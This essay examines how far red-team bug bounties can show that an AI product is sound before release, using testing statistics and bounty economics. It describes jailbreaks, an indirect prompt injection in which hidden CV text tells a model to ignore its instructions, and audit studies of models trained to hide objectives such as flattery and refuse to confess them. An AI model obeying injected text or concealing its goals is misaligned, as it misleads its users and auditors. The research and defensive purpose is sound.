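# Red-team bug bounties as evidence of AI product integrity before release

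## What a red-team bug bounty is and what it is meant to show

A red-team bug bounty pays outside testers for flaws they find by attacking an AI system. The developer sets the rules and pays for the findings it accepts. Software companies have bought reports of security bugs this way for years, and AI developers have since taken up the practice. A developer can run a bounty before releasing a product and cite the result as a reason to trust the product.

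*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified systems. A red team in the fuller sense questions a whole plan, including whether anyone should carry it out. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in existing models, which is the work a bounty pays for.

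### One report, from rules to disclosure

In *Accidental $70k Google Pixel Lock Screen Bypass* (2022), the security researcher xdavidhu describes a case that shows how a software bounty works. The researcher had accidentally found a way to open a locked Pixel phone without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. Under its published rules, Google accepted reports of such flaws and offered up to $100,000 for one that affected several or all Pixel models. The researcher sent a short report with five steps for reproducing the flaw. Google made a first check of the report and filed an internal bug within 37 minutes.

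A month of near silence followed. On day 31, an automated email told xdavidhu that another researcher had already reported the flaw, which ruled out the expected $100,000 reward. Three months after the report, Google's September update still didn't fix the flaw. xdavidhu demonstrated it to staff at Google's London office and set a deadline of 15 October for going public. Google moved its planned fix from December to November. It also made an exception and paid $70,000 because this report, though marked a duplicate, had prompted it to start work on the repair. xdavidhu held off past the deadline and published the details after the fix came out on 5 November 2022. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, in which a flaw is reported privately, the parties agree on a time for repair, and the details are then published.

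The duplicate report makes it harder to treat a bounty as evidence. Google apparently had a report of a serious flaw before xdavidhu wrote in, and had not acted on it. An outsider who counted rewards or public reports during those months would have seen no sign of the flaw.

According to Google's *Frequently asked questions* for bounty hunters, a security engineer generally starts by trying to reproduce the reported problem and assessing its impact. If the engineer files a bug with the product team, a panel then decides whether the report earns a reward, which usually takes two to three weeks. The panel can still find that the report is out of scope or a duplicate, or that the product is working as intended. Google can also close a report if it decides the impact is small enough to accept the risk.

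These judgements can change. In April 2025 another researcher reported a way to recover the phone number behind a Google account. According to Security Affairs' *A flaw could allow recovery of the phone number*, Google triaged the report in a day and awarded $1,337 a month later, because it considered exploitation unlikely. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches Critical Vulnerability That Risked Exposure of Users’ Phone Numbers* reports that a week after the award, Google raised the severity from low to medium and the payment to $5,000. It removed the faulty feature on 6 June. The volume of reports also makes them harder to judge. According to Hale (2026), *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, the code-hosting company split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in 2026 after receiving large numbers of AI-generated reports.

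### Attacks on an AI model

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot for visitors and has told it not to reveal the answers to the children's quiz. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the chatbot that gets past this rule. A narrow jailbreak might reveal only the answer about dinosaurs, while a universal jailbreak works for question after question. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required testers to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions.

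Jailbreak bounties tend to pay for universal jailbreaks, since one can get the model to answer every question in the test. A narrow jailbreak can still matter a lot. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks that led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

The museum could add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks visitors' questions and the chatbot's replies and blocks any exchange that gives away a quiz answer. A tester would then have to get past the chatbot and the classifier at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such classifiers and a bounty, run with the bounty platform HackerOne, that invited people to bypass them.

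In prompt injection, the victim can be the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model does so, and the recruiter gets a bad shortlist. David C calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the AI system. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so it falls under what the glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls a direct prompting attack.

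### Why a model's flaws are harder to pin down

With an AI model, it is less clear than with a phone lock what counts as a flaw, whether an attack has succeeded, and whether a fix has worked. Everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to open a locked phone, testers can see whether it opens, and after the patch the old steps stop working.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request and grant the same request a minute later. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that machine-learning models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that everyone expects some mistakes from them. For example, a spam filter's vendor learns almost nothing from a report that one junk email got through, but can use a report of an easy method for getting junk email through. Programmes therefore need a threshold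 for what counts as a flaw. OpenAI (2026), in the rules of its Safety Bug Bounty, accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. In the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a jailbreak response counts as a success if it earns at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would earn. Both thresholds are choices, and a stricter or looser one would change the number of flaws counted even if the system stayed the same.

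Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw also depends on policy. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under either definition, someone has to write or infer the policy. Developers write different ones, so the same jailbreak could earn thousands of dollars from one company and be rejected by another. OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, including those that only make a model rude, and runs private campaigns for certain dangerous subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that Google also excluded jailbreaks and that Meta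 accepted only privacy and security issues.

Prompt injection may also be harder to fix than SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection permanently with queries that keep commands and data separate. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers can make prompt injection rarer or less harmful but may never be able to rule it out.

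Suppose a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5% per try. The attack would then be far below OpenAI's threshold for a valid report, but an attacker who can make twenty independent tries would still have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Whether the vulnerability counts as fixed depends on how many tries the product allows and how much harm one success does.

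### The case for bounties as evidence

The idea that bounties could support public trust in AI developers comes largely from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that ethics principles are not binding, and that people trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, norms and institutions around it rather than its publicity about safety. AI developers should therefore make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and whose likelihood can be judged from evidence.

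Outsiders had little incentive, and no formal process, to look for bias and safety problems in someone else's AI system. Journalists and civil society groups did much of that work without pay from the developer. If developers paid bounties for such findings, more people would look for them, and claims about the systems would be more likely to be "verified or refuted".

Brundage and colleagues recommend pilots, which would have to settle questions such as how to price flaws of different severity, how to judge submissions, how soon to disclose them, and how to avoid perverse incentives. They also say that bounties cannot ensure that a system is safe, secure or fair, and that there may be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. A footnote adds that even a publicly advertised bounty may keep its submissions private, and that it will provide little assurance without explicit policies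 for handling them promptly and legitimately. It is easy to overlook that condition when a developer announces a good result.

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version published in *Science*, proposes bounties for *released* systems, on the grounds that some flaws in complex systems will get past any testing before release. It adds that bounties "do not shift the burden from AI developers", who should also put more resources into finding and fixing problems before release. A pre-release bounty can be one of those resources, but a developer that cited a bounty that drew few reports in place of its own testing would be shifting that burden.

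### How a bounty differs from other tests

Both papers set bounties beside red teams and audits. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, with benchmarks added; real programmes vary.

| Method | Who tests | Who pays | Who judges | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team bug bounty | Outsiders, by open call or invitation | The developer, per accepted finding | The developer or an adjudicator it appoints | The developer; testers only as the terms allow |
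| In-house red team | The developer's staff | The developer, through salaries | The developer | The developer, if it chooses |
| Contracted red team | Hired specialists | The developer, by fee | The specialists report; the developer decides what to do | Whoever the contract names, usually the developer |
| Third-party audit | An independent auditor with access to private information | The developer, the industry or taxpayers | The auditor, against a standard or a stated claim | The auditor or the developer |
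| Benchmark | Anyone who runs a fixed set of tests | Whoever runs it | A scoring rule set in advance | Whoever runs it, often the developer |

A bounty brings in outsiders and gives them a motive to succeed, but its judging and publishing can be as closed as an in-house team's. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, but it reserves the decision to Anthropic's "sole criteria and discretion" and requires testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor comes closer to meeting a sceptical outsider's needs, by examining restricted material and then testifying to whether the developer's claims are true. Avin and colleagues caution that this works only if people trust the auditor and failing an audit has consequences. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also assess the quality of red teaming. Auditors could assess a bounty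 in the same way.

Benchmarks make it easy to compare systems, but Longpre and colleagues note that people find many high-impact risks through adaptive testing. Companies can also combine different kinds of testing. OpenAI, for example, announced a security sprint with outside researchers in November 2026 while raising its top bounty reward to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

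### Product integrity in three claims

Product integrity means that the released system matches the developer's stated claims about its behaviour and safeguards, and that the developer conceals no serious flaw it knows of. This is narrower than "trust", which is too vague to test, and consists of three claims that evidence could refute.

1. A named safeguard holds. An example would be that no single prompt gets the model to answer all ten questions in a given set.
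2. The system that testers attacked is the system that customers get.
3. The developer has disclosed or repaired every serious flaw it knows of.

A bounty directly tests the safeguard claim, because one valid submission refutes the claim as stated. If there are none, how strongly that supports the claim depends on who was looking, how long they looked and how much money was offered.

Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that the system tested is the same as the one shipped. Anthropic gives its testers an alias that reflects the live version of its most advanced model and that model's classifiers, which is the right kind of arrangement. But users generally cannot see which version they have, and they cannot reproduce the old fault after a fix, as Cattell and colleagues observe. A model's name is also not enough to identify a system. Longpre and colleagues found that developers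 need the version, the access channel and the location to act on a report, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

The claim about known flaws needs a record of which flaws were reported and what was done about them. Bounty rules often restrict the disclosure of this information. Google lets researchers ask for publication on its bounty site only once a report has the status "Fixed", and Anthropic forbids testers to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Companies have decent reasons for secrecy when a jailbreak produces dangerous biological information, but outsiders still cannot tell whether a product has no unresolved flaws or has some that were not disclosed.

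Avin and colleagues distinguish trust in artefacts, which depends mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people and institutions, which also depends on motives and integrity. The safeguard claim is about an artefact, but the other two are largely about the developer's conduct, so attacking the model cannot settle them.

### Before, during and after release

A bounty's timing affects which claims it can support. Before release, a developer can still repair what testers find or hold the product back. In August 2024, Anthropic gave invited testers early access to an undeployed safeguard, with rewards of up to $15,000. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar Anthropic bounty the following May, with up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on an unreleased system. The weakness of testing at this stage is that the system may change before launch,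 sometimes because of the test.

At limited release, a small group gets the product while the developer can still change it easily. Bounties at this stage seem to be rare. The closest example the Future of Life Institute lists is a one-off program from December 2024 that let safety researchers apply for early access to frontier models, though it was more an offer of access than a bounty.

A bounty run after release lets testers attack the product customers actually use. OpenAI opened its GPT-5 bounty after the model was out. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a later one-off bounty into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Unlike a single test before launch, a continuing programme can test the product as it is updated, but its findings come too late to inform the original decision to release.

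## What theory says when attackers find nothing

If a bounty ends without a valid report, the product may be sound, or the testers may not have looked hard enough. The result supports the developer's claim only to the extent that the testers were likely to find a flaw if one existed. Most of the theory in this section covers how to estimate that likelihood, and the rest covers what the developer stood to lose.

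### Random testing and attackers

Suppose the museum draws 300 questions at random from its visitors' logs and puts them to its chatbot, which leaks no quiz answers. If a fraction p of visitors' questions would make the chatbot leak an answer, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops below 5% once p passes 1%, so the museum can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is under 1%. More generally, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, since 5% is one in twenty.

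*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the same rule for trials that record no side effects. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 adversarial prompts in the AdvBench benchmark, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, at 95% confidence. How reassuring this is depends on how rare the harm is. A model that gave harmful answers to 1 in 100 such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, but one that did so for 1 in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. Kaur therefore rejects the view that clean benchmark results are close to worthless, but argues that no benchmark of practical size could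 give much reassurance about very rare harms.

Attackers choose their questions deliberately. A leak that affects one visitor question in 10,000 is a small nuisance to the museum until someone finds that question and posts it online. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, compared replaying fixed test cases with an adaptive search that tried variants of them. The adaptive search usually produced more failures, and the gap was largest where the fixed cases had produced almost none.

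An attacker's attempts also depend on one another, because a good tester uses each refusal to plan the next attempt. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Counting this way gives much weaker bounds. After one failed campaign, the success rate for campaigns of the same kind could still be as high as 95%. After five independent failed campaigns, it could be as high as 45%, and it takes about 60 to bring the bound down to 5%.

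A single campaign can still be good evidence if it would probably have succeeded against a weak product and probably failed against an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak products and 10% of acceptable ones. For someone who thought the product equally likely to be either, one failed campaign would cut the probability that it is weak from 50% to 10%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable products, the same failure would cut the probability only to 40%. An attack success rate alone is therefore not enough to interpret a failed campaign. Kaur recommends trying the attack on a reference model that testers know to be unsafe, and says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the attack works on them.

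### A model of the search

For a bounty it is usually more practical to count testing hours, the total time that testers spend attacking the system. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, adapted a model that engineers use to predict when a system will fail, replacing running time with the attacker's effort. In its simplest form, testers have the same chance of finding a given flaw in every hour they work. If they would need M hours on average, their chance in any one hour is about 1/M, and the chance that the flaw survives T hours is

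(1 − 1/M)ᵀ ≈ exp(−T/M).

The table uses T = 1,000, about the number of hours cited at the release of Claude Fable 5. It gives results for flaws of different difficulty, assuming that someone was initially 50% sure the flaw existed.

| Mean time to find the flaw (M) | Chance that it survives 1,000 hours | Probability that it exists, after a clean test | Chance that 100,000 more hours would find it, if it exists |
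|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.005% | Almost 100% |
| 334 hours | 5% | 4.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 hours | 36.8% | 26.9% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 hours | 90.5% | 47.5% | 99.995% |
| 100,000 hours | 99.0% | 49.8% | 63.2% |

The clean 1,000-hour test rules out, at 95% confidence, any flaw that these testers would find in less than about 334 hours on average. This is the rule of three again, since 334 is about a third of 1,000.

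A clean 1,000-hour test is very weak evidence against a flaw with M = 10,000. The testers would miss such a flaw with probability exp(−0.1), or 0.905, while a product without it would always pass. The probability that the flaw exists therefore falls only from 50% to 0.905 / (0.905 + 1), or 47.5%. After release, the public may spend far more time on the product than the testers did. If 10,000 people each spend ten hours trying to break it, for a total of 100,000 hours, the chance that they all miss the flaw is exp(−10), about 1 in 22,000. A developer could honestly report a clean test and see the product broken soon after launch. Ruling out this flaw before release, at 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 hours of testing.

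A clean test is better evidence against many obscure flaws than against a single one, which may be all an attacker needs. If a product had twenty flaws with M = 10,000, testers would find one every 500 hours on average, and a 1,000-hour test would have only a 13.5% chance of finding none.

### When skill and effort vary

The formula assumes that the hourly chance of success stays constant and that every tester's hour is equally productive. Littlewood and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so their chances fall as those ideas run out, but they also learn about the system, which raises their chances. The formula may be a fair approximation if these effects roughly cancel out, and Littlewood and colleagues left it to experiment to find out whether they do.

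In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers first learn, then use standard attacks, and finally have to innovate. They expected few breaches during the learning and innovation phases and many more during the standard attack phase. In the standard attack phase, the times between breaches followed the exponential pattern that the formula assumes.

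The same total hours may represent very different searches. If a hundred people spend ten hours each, many may still be learning how the product works when they stop. Ten specialists with a hundred hours each may run out of standard attacks and start inventing new ones. The formula treats the two searches as equivalent because both total 1,000 hours, an assumption that Littlewood and colleagues call "very naïve".

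Testers may also duplicate each other's work. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours provide 1,000 hours of analysis or all try the same things. If they all tried the same things, they did only 100 hours of distinct searching, which would rule out flaws with M below about 33 hours rather than 334. Littlewood and colleagues also raise the possibility that attackers who deliberately take different approaches could do better than attackers who work independently.

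The length of a programme is an even rougher guide to effort. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) cites an estimate that the probability of finding bugs declines as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, because researchers move on to newer programmes. On that estimate, total searching grows as t^0.6, so a programme that stays open ten times as long gets only about four times as much searching.

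A group of testers may be unable to find some flaws however long they work. Suppose a jailbreak works only in Yoruba, which none of the testers speaks. For them M is infinite, but a Yoruba-speaking user might find the jailbreak in an afternoon. M therefore depends on the testers as well as on the flaw, and a developer cannot work it out from the hours of testing alone.

### Planting flaws

A developer can estimate M by planting flaws and counting how many the testers find. Suppose it plants ten, and in 1,000 hours the testers find eight of them and no real flaws. Their detection rate for flaws like the planted ones is about 80%, which implies that M is about 620 hours. A real flaw of the same difficulty would have had a 20% chance of going unfound, so a 50% belief that one exists should fall to about 17%. Because ten is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is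 wide, from 44% to 97%. If the testers had found none of the planted flaws, their failure to find real ones would be very weak evidence that none exist.

Gersbach and colleagues propose planted bugs mainly as a way to attract testers, who are more likely to take part if there is something to find. In their model, one planted bug is enough, and an easy one works best because it attracts the most people for the money. They also say a developer could use planted bugs to estimate how many researchers are active and how far they have probed. An easy bug is a poor choice for that purpose because finding it shows little more than that people took part. To show whether researchers would have found the flaws that worry the developer, a planted bug has to be as hard to find as those flaws.

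The developer also has to prove that it planted the flaw before testing began. Otherwise it could claim that a real flaw found by testers was one it had planted. Gersbach and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the developer publishes at the start and opens at the end. A notary could do the same job. Planting also means that testers attack a slightly different system from the one customers will get, so the developer has to remove the planted flaws and show that it changed nothing else.

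Researchers have already used planted flaws to test auditors of AI systems. In a 2025 Anthropic study, teams with different levels of access audited a language model trained with a hidden objective. A single model is limited evidence for general conclusions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

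The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, which is roughly what a bounty hunter has, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. With that tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confession. The tool gave little advantage on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confession.

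Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, got a much higher detection rate on a different kind of system. They trained eight statistical models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies, for example, underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 16 minutes per run. It also produced many other reports, and 60% of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check failed a test they had fixed in advance. A bounty that accepted reports from such an auditor would need a lot of triage, and an hour of the auditor's testing would not be equivalent to an hour of a person's.

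The gap between 35.5% and 96% suggests that a detection rate for one kind of flaw may not apply to another. A developer also needs to check that the flaws it plants work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with a preregistered test. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find.

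### Comparing two teams

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, needs no planted flaws. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked. For a bounty, each catch is the set of flaws that one of two independent teams finds.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found half of the flaws team A found. If it also found half of all the flaws, the estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 / 10). The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

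*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of computer-checked mathematics, reports that software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. The study uses a two-list estimate called the Chapman formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the two teams' counts and m is the number found by both. For these two teams, the formula gives an estimated total of 29.5.

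The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. If the teams divide the product between them, they will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, both teams will find the easy ones and the estimate will be too low. This second problem is likely to be serious for a bounty. Suppose any competent team would have found the 10 shared flaws. The teams then found 10 and 5 harder flaws with no overlap, and for those the Chapman formula gives a total of 65. The estimate of unseen flaws rises from 5 to 50. An estimate based on zero overlap is very unreliable, but the increase shows how much the lower figure depends on the easy flaws.

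With AI models, it can also be unclear whether two reports describe the same flaw. If an adjudicator decided that two of the 10 jailbreaks counted as shared were each a pair of different flaws, the overlap would fall to 8 and the simple estimate would rise from 30 to 37.5.

Duplicate reports contain the information that these methods need, though bounty programmes usually treat them as a nuisance, as Google did with the Pixel lock screen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) shows another way to use them. If users run into defects 1,000 times and six defects turn up exactly once, the chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect is, on average, at most 6 in 1,000. The result assumes that users run into defects at random, so it applies only loosely to attackers. When nobody has found anything, there are no duplicates to count, and planted flaws are the better check.

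### What an unclaimed reward is worth

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter proposes measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the least anyone could expect to spend finding and exploiting a flaw in it. If a developer offers a fixed reward for each new flaw and repairs every flaw reported, anyone who can find one for less than the reward profits by reporting it. Schechter argues that when the reports stop, the cost to break must be at least as high as the reward.

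Schechter also explains how to compare products. If a company can buy a working attack on its rival's product for $100 while its own $250 reward goes unclaimed, it can say its product is harder to break. To avoid overpaying, the company can start with a small reward and raise it over time. Testers who wait for a higher reward risk losing it to someone else. Schechter gives a successful example from the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke its keys. He thinks this may have helped persuade industry to adopt RSA's system.

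An unclaimed reward can be weak evidence because testers have to decide whether to search before they know if there is anything to find. Schneier puts a competent cryptanalyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour, in 1998 prices. At that rate, a $25,000 reward pays for 200 hours. A tester who cares only about money and is certain a flaw exists should look for it only if they expect finding it to take less than 200 hours. If they think there is a 50% chance it exists, the limit falls to 100 hours. A flaw that takes 10,000 hours to find would cost about $1.25 million to find, so an unclaimed $25,000 reward is no evidence against it. Some people do search for fun or reputation, and how testers respond to larger rewards in practice is a separate, empirical question.

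In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) accepts much of Schechter's scheme but finds further problems. A flaw may be worth more to a criminal than to the developer, so the finder may never report it. The finder may also report the flaw and then sell it to criminals, who can use it until the repair is ready. An engineer could plant a subtle flaw, have a friend report it, and share the reward. New flaws also tend to appear after release, when customers use the product in ways testers did not anticipate. Ozment still thinks the reward is useful for comparing products.

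An unclaimed reward seems to be evidence of a product's integrity only under fairly strict conditions. The reward has to be open to anyone with the necessary skill, testers have to trust that the developer will pay, and the developer has to repair the flaws they find. The last condition is hard for AI developers to meet, because their repairs are often only partial. The most persuasive record would be a series of flaws that testers were paid for finding and the developer repaired, followed by a long period in which a rising reward went unclaimed. A single reward that nobody claimed is much weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody tried.

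Schneier makes this last point about contests in general. If he offered $10,000 to the first person to steal a book from his shelf and nobody did, his house might still be easy to burgle. Perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer, or one broke in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

He also objects that organisers define success too narrowly and give contestants too little to work with. In the mid-1980s the designers of an encryption method called FEAL published a coded message and offered a prize for reading it. Nobody won, although cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly. AI bounties can have a similar problem. In OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty, a prompt that got nine dangerous answers out of ten would not have qualified as the required universal jailbreak, but few people would call a safeguard sound if it allowed those nine answers.

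Schneier's argument is decisive against a company that announces a prize and treats the lack of a winner as proof. His claim that contests "generally don't produce useful data" goes too far if the organiser records who searched and for how long. A thousand hours of work by competent testers rules out the easier flaws. He says the true measure of trustworthiness is how much analysis people have done, and a well-documented bounty can add to it. He also approves of a few contests, including one that offered $10,000 for the best attack, however partial, on his own cipher, Twofish. Such a contest produces information even if nobody breaks the system.

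### The bounty as a costly signal

Customers might learn something from a developer's willingness to run a bounty, as well as from what the testers did. Ozment describes software as a "market of lemons", in which buyers cannot tell secure products from insecure ones, so producers cannot charge more for security and have little reason to invest in it. A bounty could help buyers tell the difference if developers found it worth running only when their products were secure.

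Let R be the reward, L the developer's loss if a failure becomes public, and G its gain if customers believe that the product is strong. Suppose testers break a strong product with probability s and a weak one with the higher probability w. The expected cost of the bounty is s(R + L) for the strong product and w(R + L) for the weak one. If customers are persuaded by the announcement of the bounty, it separates the two products only when

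s(R + L) < G < w(R + L).

If G is below this range, even the strong developer will not run a bounty. If G is above it, the weak developer will run one too, so customers will learn nothing from seeing a bounty.

Suppose s is 5%, w is 80%, the reward is $25,000 and G is $5 million. If developers can keep failures private, L is zero. The bounty costs the strong developer $1,250 on average and the weak one $20,000. Both sums are far below $5 million, so both developers will run the bounty. Raising the reward to $250,000 would not change this.

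Suppose that the developer must publish any failure, and that a published failure would cost it $20 million in lost sales and reputation. The expected cost rises to about $1 million for the strong developer and $16 million for the weak one. The $5 million gain lies between them, so only the strong developer has a reason to take part. With the other numbers unchanged, this holds as long as a published failure would cost between about $6.2 million and $100 million. The $25,000 reward has almost no effect on this calculation, although it matters for attracting testers.

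The developer has to commit to publication before testing starts. If customers believed only a clean result and ignored the announcement, a weak developer with a 20% chance of a clean result could run ten private bounties and publish only a successful one. If the results were independent, it would have an 89% chance of at least one clean result, at an expected cost of no more than $200,000 in rewards.

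A weak search also makes the signal easier to fake. Suppose the weak product's only flaw has M = 10,000 and testers spend 1,000 hours looking for it. Then w is 9.5%, and a published failure would have to cost the weak developer about $53 million, rather than $6.2 million, to deter it from seeking the same $5 million gain.

Publication can deter good developers too. Ozment imagines a company that runs a public bounty and repairs four flaws. A competitor that runs no bounty points out that nobody has reported any flaws in its own product, and wins over the first company's customers. If customers punish minor published flaws as much as serious ones, s will be nearly as high as w, since testers will find something in almost any product.

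## What larger rewards buy in practice

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty by up to 200%, the first substantial change since 2013. The top reward for a flaw in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important systems hardly changed. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used the company's internal records to study how testers responded. The researchers all held posts at Google, so the company was in effect studying its own programme, but outsiders could not have got the data.

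### How the study worked

A report counted as a bug only if Google's reviewers classed it as a vulnerability and passed it to a product team. Most reports did not meet both conditions, and duplicates counted once. The records ran from January 2023 to December 2024, covering 18 months before the reward increase and six months from July 2024 onwards.

Rewards rose in Google's main bounty and in a Cloud bounty that Google split off from it in October 2024. Together, these programmes supplied 957 bugs from 487 researchers. Wang and colleagues compared them with two programmes whose rewards stayed about the same, one for abuse of Google's products and one for its open-source software. Those two supplied 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

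Economists call this design an event study. It compares outcomes before and after a dated change, and checks whether similar groups that missed the change moved in the same way. To measure how strongly testers responded, the study uses the elasticity of supply:

elasticity = (% change in bugs per month) / (% change in average payment per bug).

An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the pay doubles the number of bugs. Across all bugs, the average payment rose by 177% and the number of bugs by 37%, so the elasticity was about 0.21. At that rate, doubling the pay would bring about a fifth more bugs.

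| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0: systems where a flaw has global impact | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit: reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

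The Tier 0 counts and payment change are worked out from other figures in the study.

### A weak result for the total, a stronger one for valuable bugs

The monthly total rose by about 13 bugs. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large (p = 0.007), but something other than the money could have caused it. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the July 2024 reward increase, and measured the jump between the lines at that point. This method, called a regression discontinuity, guards against mistaking an existing upward trend for an effect of the reward. It gave a jump of about 10 bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 fewer to 28 more, so the true effect on the total could be zero.

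The rise in the total also disappeared when the analysis excluded bugs in Google's Cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the main bounty's bugs. Publicity for the new Cloud bounty may have attracted reports by itself. A large grant that Google offered to leading researchers in December may also have drawn them away from the rest of the main bounty.

The evidence that larger rewards increase the number of valuable bugs found is stronger. Tier 0 bugs rose from about one every three months to more than three a month, with a jump of 2.3 a month in July 2024 (p = 0.028). High-merit bugs tripled, though their jump was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Both increases remained when Cloud bugs were excluded, and the comparison programmes showed no significant change.

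The exact elasticities deserve much less weight. The Tier 0 estimate rests on about six bugs before the increase, which is why its interval is so wide. Google also redrew the categories in its reward table in July 2024, so reviewers might have put some of the extra Tier 0 bugs in another category a month earlier. Average payments are a noisy measure too, since they rose by 76% in the comparison programmes, where Google had not raised the rewards. The elasticity for bugs of high or critical severity was hardly larger than for bugs in general.

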